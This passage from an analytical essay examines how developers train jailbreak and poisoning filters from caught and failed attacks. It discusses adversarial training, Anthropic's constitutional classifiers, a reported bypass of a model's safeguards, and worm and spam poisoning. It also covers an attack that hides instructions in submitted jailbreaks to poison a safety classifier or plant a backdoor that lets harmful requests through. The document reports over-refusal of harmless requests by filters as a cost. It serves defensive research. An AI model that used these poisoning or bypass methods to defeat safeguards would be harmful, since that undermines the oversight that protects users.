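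5. Test the system on new attacks of the same types, on altered versions of those attacks, and on harmless prompts.

Training the classifier on one example of each attack strategy, along with variations of those examples, cut the success rate by 99.6% for new attacks of the same types and by 93.6% for altered versions of those types. Much of the improvement came from the variations. Across both tests, attacks succeeded 12% of the time when the classifier had trained only on the original examples, and about 1.3% of the time when it had also trained on all the variations.

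Some of the variations were useless. One was supposed to be a dangerous request but was instead a question about how to make a device to warn a community of an emergency, so the classifier trained on a harmless request labelled as an attack. The method evidently works despite some mistakes like this.

In a simpler defence, a language model wrote text patterns that matched the known attacks. This also worked well against new attacks of the same types, but its effectiveness fell much more against the altered versions. Digital fingerprints have a similar weakness against Poison Fountain.

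Peng and colleagues found that retraining made the classifier refuse harmless prompts only slightly more often. But they took the harmless prompts for both training and testing from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They acknowledge that this probably made the result look better. Their method also depends on someone noticing a successful attack after it happens, so it suits cases where one success does little damage.

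### Why successes are better for training the model

A developer can also train the model itself on an attack paired with the response the model should have given. As with inoculation prompting, an example changes the model less if the model already tends to give the desired response. If a model refuses one jailbreak with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.05, training on the second will, in the simplest case, change the model 95 times as much as training on the first.

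Some attacks fail only by luck, though. If the model refuses a jailbreak with probability 0.6, most logged attempts will be failures, but training on that jailbreak will still change the model 40 times as much as training on one the model refuses with probability 0.99. A developer could find these cases by running each failed attempt ten more times. If the model refuses with probability 0.6, at least one of the ten reruns would succeed over 99% of the time, compared with about 10% of the time if it refuses with probability 0.99.

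*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a method that uses both failed and successful attacks. The researchers made several disguised versions of each harmful request and kept only the cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. This left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on the model. They then trained the model to treat the disguised request as it had treated the plain one. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) applies the same idea to just 100 harmful requests and their disguised versions.

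These pairs resemble near misses, because both requests are for the same thing and only the disguise can explain why the model answered only one. Logs of a persistent attacker's requests may contain similar pairs, if the attacker tried the plain request first.

Google DeepMind used a related method to train Gemini 2.5 against indirect prompt injections, described in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first created varied conversations in which an assistant uses tools and handles private information. They then ran automated attacks, which produced thousands of hidden instructions that made the model try to leak the information. Finally, they repeated the attacks with a warning in the prompt and kept the responses in which the attack failed and the model did what the user wanted. They fine-tuned the model on the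 attacks paired with these responses.

The researchers needed successful attacks to find the model's mistakes, but they also needed examples of the same attacks failing, because those contained the correct responses for the model to learn.

The table shows how often each program's best attack succeeded, in percent. The programs could adapt their attacks to the target model. The training examples included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

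| Attack program | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam Search | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

The average attack success rate fell by 47 percentage points, from 89% to 42%. (Shi and colleagues call this a reduction of about 47%, but they mean percentage points.) The biggest improvement was against Beam Search, which produces strings of random tokens, while TAP, which writes ordinary language, remained effective. Gemini 2.5 also differed from Gemini 2.0 in other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the training.

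In an easier test, Shi and colleagues tried 1,799 prompts containing attacks designed for Gemini 2.0, and the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. A developer who tests a new model only on logged attacks would get a similarly flattering result, because nobody wrote those attacks for the new model.

In one test, adversarial training also did less than a simple warning instruction. Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5, which had the training, cut TAP's success rate with the calendar tool from 94.6% to 6.2%, but the same warning had already kept the rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, which did not. Shi and colleagues recommend combining several defences, and say that adversarial training is necessary but not sufficient.

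They also dispute the common view that such training always makes a model worse at ordinary tasks. As evidence, they say that one version of Gemini 2.5 matched other top models on a public leaderboard where users compare answers. This result doesn't show how good the model would have been without the training.

### What failed attempts might teach a classifier

A separate classifier can learn from attacks that the model refused, because a request is equally harmful whether or not the model answers it. Failed attempts are also far more common than successful ones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people attacked assistants built on 22 models from the leading developers. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 succeeded, so there were about 28 failures for every success.

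The organisers used only successful attacks in their 4,700-attack benchmark for testing other models. They also converted the text of each successful attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then linked attacks with very similar numbers to find templates that worked on several models and tasks. A developer could group failed attacks in the same way to learn which ideas attackers keep trying, and to stop thousands of copies of one idea from dominating a training set.

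The competition's failures would be fairly easy to label because the participants were there to attack the models. Documents requested from Poison Fountain can likewise be labeled by their source. A company's own logs are harder to use because many refused requests are harmless. Just after Fable 5's release, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" made Anthropic's filters switch the user to a weaker model. A classifier trained on refused requests as examples of attacks would learn to repeat such mistakes.

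Failed attempts might also be the wrong attacks to learn from. A classifier is most useful against attacks that the model would otherwise answer. If most failures are crude, a classifier trained on them may learn to block requests that the model already refuses.

But an attack that fails against one model may work against another. In the competition, the weaker models were vulnerable to many attacks that people had designed for other models. A company could therefore use failed attacks on its strongest model to look for problems in its cheaper ones.

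No published experiment appears to directly compare failed and successful attempts as training data, so the case for training classifiers on failed attempts, though plausible, is unproven. The competition's records would be large enough for such an experiment. Researchers could train copies of the same classifier on 30,000 successes, 30,000 failures, or 15,000 of each, and set all the copies to refuse the same share of harmless requests. They could then test the copies on attacks by people whose attempts weren't in the training data.

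Failed attacks show developers where their defences are working. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analysed a ten-day contest with 217 active participants. About 98% completed the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the final one, and participants struggled most with defences that had several steps. A developer who recorded only successful attacks wouldn't know how many attackers each defence had stopped.

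### Constitutional classifiers and their synthetic attacks

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers show that a developer can build a strong defence without relying mainly on caught attacks. As with LightShed, the defenders produced the bad examples themselves. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that the researchers started with a "constitution", a set of written rules about which content is harmful and which is acceptable. They used these rules to generate synthetic training examples, made altered versions of them, and added large amounts of harmless text to limit false positives. Anthropic reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks on Claude from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test.

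Real attacks still influenced the design of the classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version, in which a classifier reads each answer together with the question. The team made this change after further attacks revealed weaknesses in the older version. They also used records of past attacks to set the threshold of one classifier, and about 7,000 exchanges with attackers to compare several others. Those exchanges came only from people whose attempts had never been used for training, which suggests that some other people's attempts had been.

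The latest version checks all traffic with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier for further checking. Anthropic says the system adds about 1% to the computing required.

The team offered bounties to people who attacked each version. An attack counted as a high-risk success if it obtained answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The table also shows the share of real users' requests that each version would have refused.

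| Version | Attempts | High-risk successes | Successes per 100,000 attempts | Users' requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt for comparison | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

There are too few successes to rank these versions with confidence. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 successes on average. If the attempts were independent, the chance of seeing one success or none would still be about 12%. The latest version's clearest advantage is its much lower running cost.

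Together, the four tests produced only 21 high-risk successes in about 1.7 million attempts. As defences improve, a developer has fewer successes to learn from, so failures become the main evidence of what attackers are trying. This may be the best argument for keeping failed attempts. But more examples don't always help. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on about a quarter of their dataset and found that using more made no difference.

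### A real bypass in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Amazon researchers then bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, after learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company trained an improved classifier to block the behaviour the Amazon researchers had described. The new classifier blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

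This is a real example of the kind of response that Peng and colleagues tested. Like their figure of 99.6%, the result covers only a technique that the developer had already seen. The announcement has no equivalent figure for altered versions, which an attacker would presumably try next.

The bypass also seems to have given the researchers little they couldn't have got elsewhere. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model it tried could produce the same exploit code. A jailbreak can therefore get past a filter without giving the attacker a new ability.

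In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks used in cyberattacks. It considers how much the attacker gains over existing tools, how many tasks the technique works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. If the attacker gains nothing over existing tools, the jailbreak gets the lowest rating, whatever the other factors are. A response that is dangerous one year could be trivial a few years later, once ordinary tools can produce it. A developer should therefore keep the response, not just a note that the attack worked.

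Anthropic also invited security researchers to submit any further jailbreaks they find in Fable 5. These submissions should be better training examples than most logged conversations, because a person has already identified the attack and explained it.

### Harmless requests that the defences refuse

In *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Poireault (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that Fable 5's new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how much more often.

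Anthropic deliberately accepts some of these mistakes. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It also accepted a high number of false positives in biology at launch. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, so the user usually gets an answer from a less capable model.

*Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* gives an idea of how quickly the cost can rise. For this 2024 paper, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on three different mixtures of attacks and harmless prompts:

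| Mixture | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Middle | 0.55% | 2.7% |
| Strictest | 0.39% | 4.3% |

The strictest mixture stops 16 more attacks out of every 10,000 than the middle one, but it also refuses 160 more harmless prompts out of every 10,000. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, the model would refuse about 10,000 more harmless requests for each additional attack it stopped. The ratio in real use would probably be lower, because many of the harmless test prompts used persuasive wording that most users wouldn't.

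The constitutional classifiers do much better. The latest version flagged 0.05% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% reported for the original system, but their own rebuild of the older design had already reduced the rate to 0.073%. These figures include correct refusals, so the share of requests wrongly refused must be lower.

But those classifiers look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few people ask about. Cybersecurity is harder to filter because programmers have good reasons to look for vulnerabilities in their own code. An average over all traffic can hide the effect on these programmers. If 1% of requests concern cybersecurity and a filter wrongly blocks 5% of them, the overall refusal rate rises by only 0.05 percentage points. A developer should therefore also test a filter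 on harmless requests that resemble attacks, as *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* did with its models.

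## How attackers can exploit a defence that learns from attacks

A builder who trains a filter on caught attacks is using material that attackers wrote. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) points out that traditional computer security keeps outsiders away from a system, whereas dataset builders accept data from them. A collection of negative examples is an extreme case, because many of its items come from people who want the filter to fail. Security researchers studied this problem about twenty years ago, in programs that learned to recognise computer worms and spam.

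### Worm signatures

A worm is a program that spreads by breaking into one computer after another. Researchers built systems that captured copies of a new worm and worked out a signature, a pattern that security software could use to block it. One version of a system called Polygraph looked for byte strings that appeared in every captured copy, then blocked any traffic that contained all of them. Ideally, the shared strings would be only those the worm needs to break in.

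Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) showed in *Paragraph* that a worm's author could add decoys, strings the worm doesn't need, to mislead a defence that learns a signature from captured copies. If all the captured copies share some decoys, those decoys become part of the signature, and later copies without them get through. Better labelling wouldn't help, because every captured copy is a real worm with the correct label.

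Collecting more samples does help, but slowly. Suppose there are d possible decoys and each copy of the worm contains any given one with probability p. After s samples, about d × p^s decoys have appeared in every sample, and the signature misses this share of new copies:

1 − p^(d × p^s)

With 400 decoys and p = 0.995, the signature misses about 70% of new copies after 100 samples, 15% after 500 and 1% after 1,000. Meanwhile, the worm keeps spreading. In a simulation with a million vulnerable computers, Polygraph stopped a worm that used no decoys after it had infected 4,990 computers, or about 0.5%, but a worm with decoys infected up to 33%. The simulation favoured the defenders because it assumed that each new signature reached every computer instantly.

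A rival system, Hamsa, stopped adding strings to a signature once the signature matched little enough innocent traffic. Given the same decoys and 100 samples, Hamsa missed only 5% of new copies. But the problem extends beyond Polygraph. *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation*, a later conference talk, presents lower bounds on how quickly any system that extracts patterns this way can find a correct signature when an adversary supplies the samples.

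In some cases, more samples don't help. Another version of Polygraph resisted the decoys described above by giving each string a score and adding up the scores. Newsome and colleagues showed that decoys taken from legitimate traffic could still defeat it. The system would then either block some legitimate traffic or miss every copy of the worm, however many copies it had captured.

### Spam full of ordinary words

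Spam filters have a similar weakness. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) studied SpamBayes, a filter based on word counts. They added spam full of ordinary words to its training data, and SpamBayes learned to treat those words as signs of spam. When the added messages made up 1% of the training data, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, enough that most people would turn it off.

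The attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests, because the attack messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the training messages, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the other mail combined.

A more precise attack blocks one particular message. For example, a company might try to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid by sending the customer spam that mentions the competitor's name, products and staff. Nelson and colleagues tested this on 20 target messages. An attacker who could guess 30% of the words in a message changed how SpamBayes classified it 60% of the time.

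They proposed a defence that measures what each new message would do to the filter before accepting it for training:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages from the existing mail.
2. Train the filter on the 20 messages, with and without the new one.
3. Compare how many test messages each version classifies correctly.
4. Repeat with four more draws, and discard the new message if it makes the filter much worse on average.

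This check caught every message in the broad attack and wrongly flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. The result is promising, but the test was small enough that the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 2.5%.

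The check failed against the precise attack because the test messages didn't include the competitor's bid, which hadn't arrived yet. A builder can only measure harm to the kinds of items in the test set.

### A safety classifier that rejects harmless questions

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a method that Peng and colleagues developed. In that method, a language model writes variations on a few caught jailbreaks, and a classifier trains on them. The language model has to read the jailbreaks, so an attacker can hide instructions in one. Huang and colleagues used such instructions to make the model write harmless requests, which then entered the training set labelled as attacks.

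In one experiment, the attacker could add jailbreaks to the collection used to train the defence, but couldn't change any labels or harmless examples. With 18 planted jailbreaks, the attacker controlled about 1% of a training set of 6,000. After training on this set, Meta's Llama Guard 4 classifier rejected every multiple-choice question in one test and 98% of questions about professional law in another. When trained without the planted jailbreaks, it rejected almost none.

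The damage could be quite narrow. In tests on five subjects, the classifier rejected an average of 77.8% of questions on the targeted subject and 4.7% of those on other subjects. An attacker could also target a name, for example to make an assistant refuse questions about a competitor's product. The results for harmless requests in general are less clear, because the paper gives up to 88% in one place and 39% to 50% in another.

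Huang and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made the classifier accept up to 96% of harmful requests containing a chosen theme. Every example they planted for this carried the label "attack", so bad negatives can make a filter too lenient as well as too strict.

According to the paper, Anthropic uses this kind of rapid retraining in its safeguards. But the researchers tested a reconstruction that used different models, so the results don't show how vulnerable Anthropic's system is. The attacks on worm, spam and jailbreak filters described here were all experiments, but attackers have also corrupted learning systems outside the laboratory. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning research, gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned offensive statements from its users.

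### A filter mostly collects what it already catches

A collection of caught attacks can mislead a builder even if nobody has tampered with it, because it leaves out the attacks that got through. If a filter faces 1,000 attacks of type A and 1,000 of type B, and catches 90% of type A and 5% of type B, the collection will contain 900 type A attacks and only 50 type B attacks, even though both types were equally common.

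| | Caught | Missed | Share of all caught attacks | Share of all missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 900 | 100 | 95% | 10% |
| Type B | 50 | 950 | 5% | 90% |

A builder who retrains the filter on the 950 caught attacks will mostly improve it against type A, which it already handled well. If the retrained filter catches 95% of type A and 10% of type B, it will catch 50 more attacks of each type than before but still miss 900 of type B.

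If attackers notice that type A rarely works, they may switch. Suppose they next send 200 attacks of type A and 1,800 of type B. The retrained filter catches 190 and 180 of them, or 18.5% of the total, compared with 47.5% before. It has improved against both types and yet catches far fewer attacks. (The switch does have one benefit for the builder, since nearly half of the newly caught attacks are type B.)

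The problem gets worse if the builder also trains the filter on accepted items as good examples. The 950 missed attacks of type B then enter the filter's training set labelled as good, with only 50 labelled as bad, and the filter may become more confident in accepting type B.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, tested how serious this problem is for jailbreaks. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They also retrained a detector every week on its own decisions, without new human labels. When they set each detector to reject one harmless prompt in 1,000, the retrained one missed only 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while the one that was not retrained missed about 4%. Retraining with correct labels did no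 better than retraining on the detector's own decisions.

A filter can learn from the attacks it catches when attacks change slowly, because it recognises enough of each new version to keep up. But the data probably favoured this method, since Piet and colleagues created 3,000 of the jailbreaks by combining 76 templates with different harmful requests. They also assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector. They acknowledge that this kind of retraining fails against completely new attacks.

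To catch attacks that the retrained detector misses, the researchers built a second detector that looks at what a prompt does. It starts with prompts that produced a harmful answer, separates the disguise from the request, and tries the same disguise on ten other harmful requests. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, it flags the prompt. When allowed to wrongly flag 1% of harmless prompts, this method still missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, but it caught some unfamiliar attacks that the retrained detector had missed. The researchers considered using the retrained detector to choose which prompts to examine, but decided against it because the second detector would then never examine the attacks that the retrained one misses.

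### Whether to keep rejects secret

An attacker who learns what a filter rejected can change the next attempt. Someone attacking a chatbot sees the refusal immediately. Someone who poisons web pages usually gets no response, but can search a public dataset such as FineWeb for the pages, or run the dataset's published filters on them before posting. Attackers can also adapt quickly, as Poison Fountain did with 11 new versions that each took effect without any action by the site owners.

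Some evidence suggests that builders can limit the damage by hiding the contents of a training set, so that attackers have to guess what it contains. Nelson and colleagues found that attacks on SpamBayes worked better when the attacker knew more about the victim's mail. A list of words from online discussions did considerably more harm than a dictionary, because it included the slang and misspellings found in real messages.

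Attackers can often guess what defenders hide well enough to succeed. Newsome and colleagues simulated a worm that used decoys in two ways. It infected 33.0% of vulnerable computers with a method that required the attacker to find out whenever the defenders published a new signature, and 30.5% with a method that didn't require this information. Hiding the updates would have achieved very little in that simulation. Cinà and colleagues describe a more general method, in which an attacker collects similar data, trains a substitute model and designs the attack against that. Such attacks often work on the real model too.

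Secrecy also hurts other defenders. If two builders keep their lists of poisoned sites secret, each will miss sites the other has found. Researchers also can't look for weaknesses in a defence they can't see. Peng and colleagues published their code and the jailbreaks they used, and Huang and colleagues used both to find the flaw in the method. Before publishing, Huang and colleagues told the developers they thought the flaw might affect, so that they had a chance to fix it. Zhang and colleagues' measurements of which poison gets through which filter are similarly useful to both attackers and defenders.

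A reasonable compromise would be to hide details that attackers could use right away, such as a live filter's threshold and the latest attacks it caught, and to publish older details. A builder shouldn't rely on a filter that works only while nobody knows how it was trained.

### Safeguards for learning from rejects

The obvious first defence is to use trusted labels, which keep harmless items out of the negative examples. Newsome and colleagues say that defenders can label worms very reliably by running the vulnerable software and watching whether a sample breaks in. This is too slow for all traffic, but it works for choosing training examples. Text is harder to label, and language models are more reliable at some labelling tasks than others. Zhang and colleagues had people and models label rude posts on Reddit. The best model agreed with the final human labels at a kappa of 0.72, about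 as well as three people had agreed with one another before discussing their labels (0.69). Language models did much worse at finding the errors in Poison Fountain's output.

A builder also has to check the variations that a language model writes from submitted jailbreaks. In the attack by Huang and colleagues, the planted jailbreaks were genuine attacks, and the wrong labels appeared only on the variations. A builder who checked only the submitted jailbreaks would have missed the problem.

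Worm decoys and spam full of ordinary words can work even when every sample is labelled correctly, because they make the filter learn the wrong reason for the label. Newsome and colleagues recommend finding out which part of a sample does the damage and training only on that part. Watching a program run can reveal the harmful part of a worm, but to find a false statement in a document, a builder would need something like the original version to compare it with.

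Limiting the influence of each source should help too. In the attack on SpamBayes, each message could contain 90,000 different words. If the filter had counted only the first 1,000 words of any message, the attacker would have needed about 90 times as many messages to cover the same vocabulary. Goldblum and colleagues discuss a more general approach called differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can change a model. It gives some protection against a small number of poisoned examples. But in systems that combine updates from many users, these techniques can make it harder to see which user sent a bad update.

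Limits of this kind work best when new sources are hard to create. Huang and colleagues needed only 18 jailbreaks, so an attacker with 18 accounts could submit one from each. Their method then turned each jailbreak into about three training examples. A builder who generates more variations per jailbreak gives each account more influence.

Testing a filter on attacks made after its training data was collected gives a more realistic idea of how well it works. Piet and colleagues' fixed detector looked almost perfect when they tested it close to the month it had trained on, and its weakness appeared only over the following months. A builder should also test every retrained filter on harmless items, grouped by subject and format, because an overall rejection rate can hide narrow damage like that caused by Huang and colleagues. No test can include every name or subject an attacker might choose,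 so it also makes sense to run the old and new filters on the same recent requests and read some of the ones they classify differently.

Auditing accepted items addresses the selection problem. Suppose the 2,000 attacks in the example arrive with 98,000 good items, and the filter accepts all the good ones. A random sample of 1,000 accepted items would contain about 11 attacks, about ten of them type B. The builder could learn more from those ten than from the next hundred examples of type A.

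Random audits won't work when attacks are very rare, as poisoned documents in a web dataset probably are. Choosing items by some sign of harm that doesn't depend on the filter is better. When Piet and colleagues assembled a set of harmless prompts, they read the 1,200 that had made a language model produce toxic answers, and found 54 jailbreaks. If those were the only jailbreaks in the set, a random sample of 1,200 prompts would have contained about three.

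A builder can avoid most of these problems by generating their own negative examples, as LightShed's creators did when they ran poisoning tools on clean pictures. An attacker then can't choose which examples the collection contains, and the builder can produce as many of type B as of type A. For the same reason, Newsome and colleagues recommended getting malicious samples from a source that isn't malicious. But the builder has to know that type B exists, which usually means that somebody has already caught an example.

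An attacker can influence the examples that a builder generates from a caught attack. Huang and colleagues tested two defences against instructions hidden in jailbreaks. In the first, a language model screened each jailbreak. It missed 10.3% of those with hidden instructions and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. The second tried to remove the hidden instructions and keep the rest, but it worked badly, often leaving either nothing or fragments of the instructions. A builder should therefore probably discard any jailbreak that the screen flags.

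The other defence used Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore hidden instructions, to write the variations. The classifier then rejected none of the harmless law questions, down from 98%. However, the planted instructions were fixed and handwritten, and the researchers expect that an attacker who adapted them to the new model could do much better.
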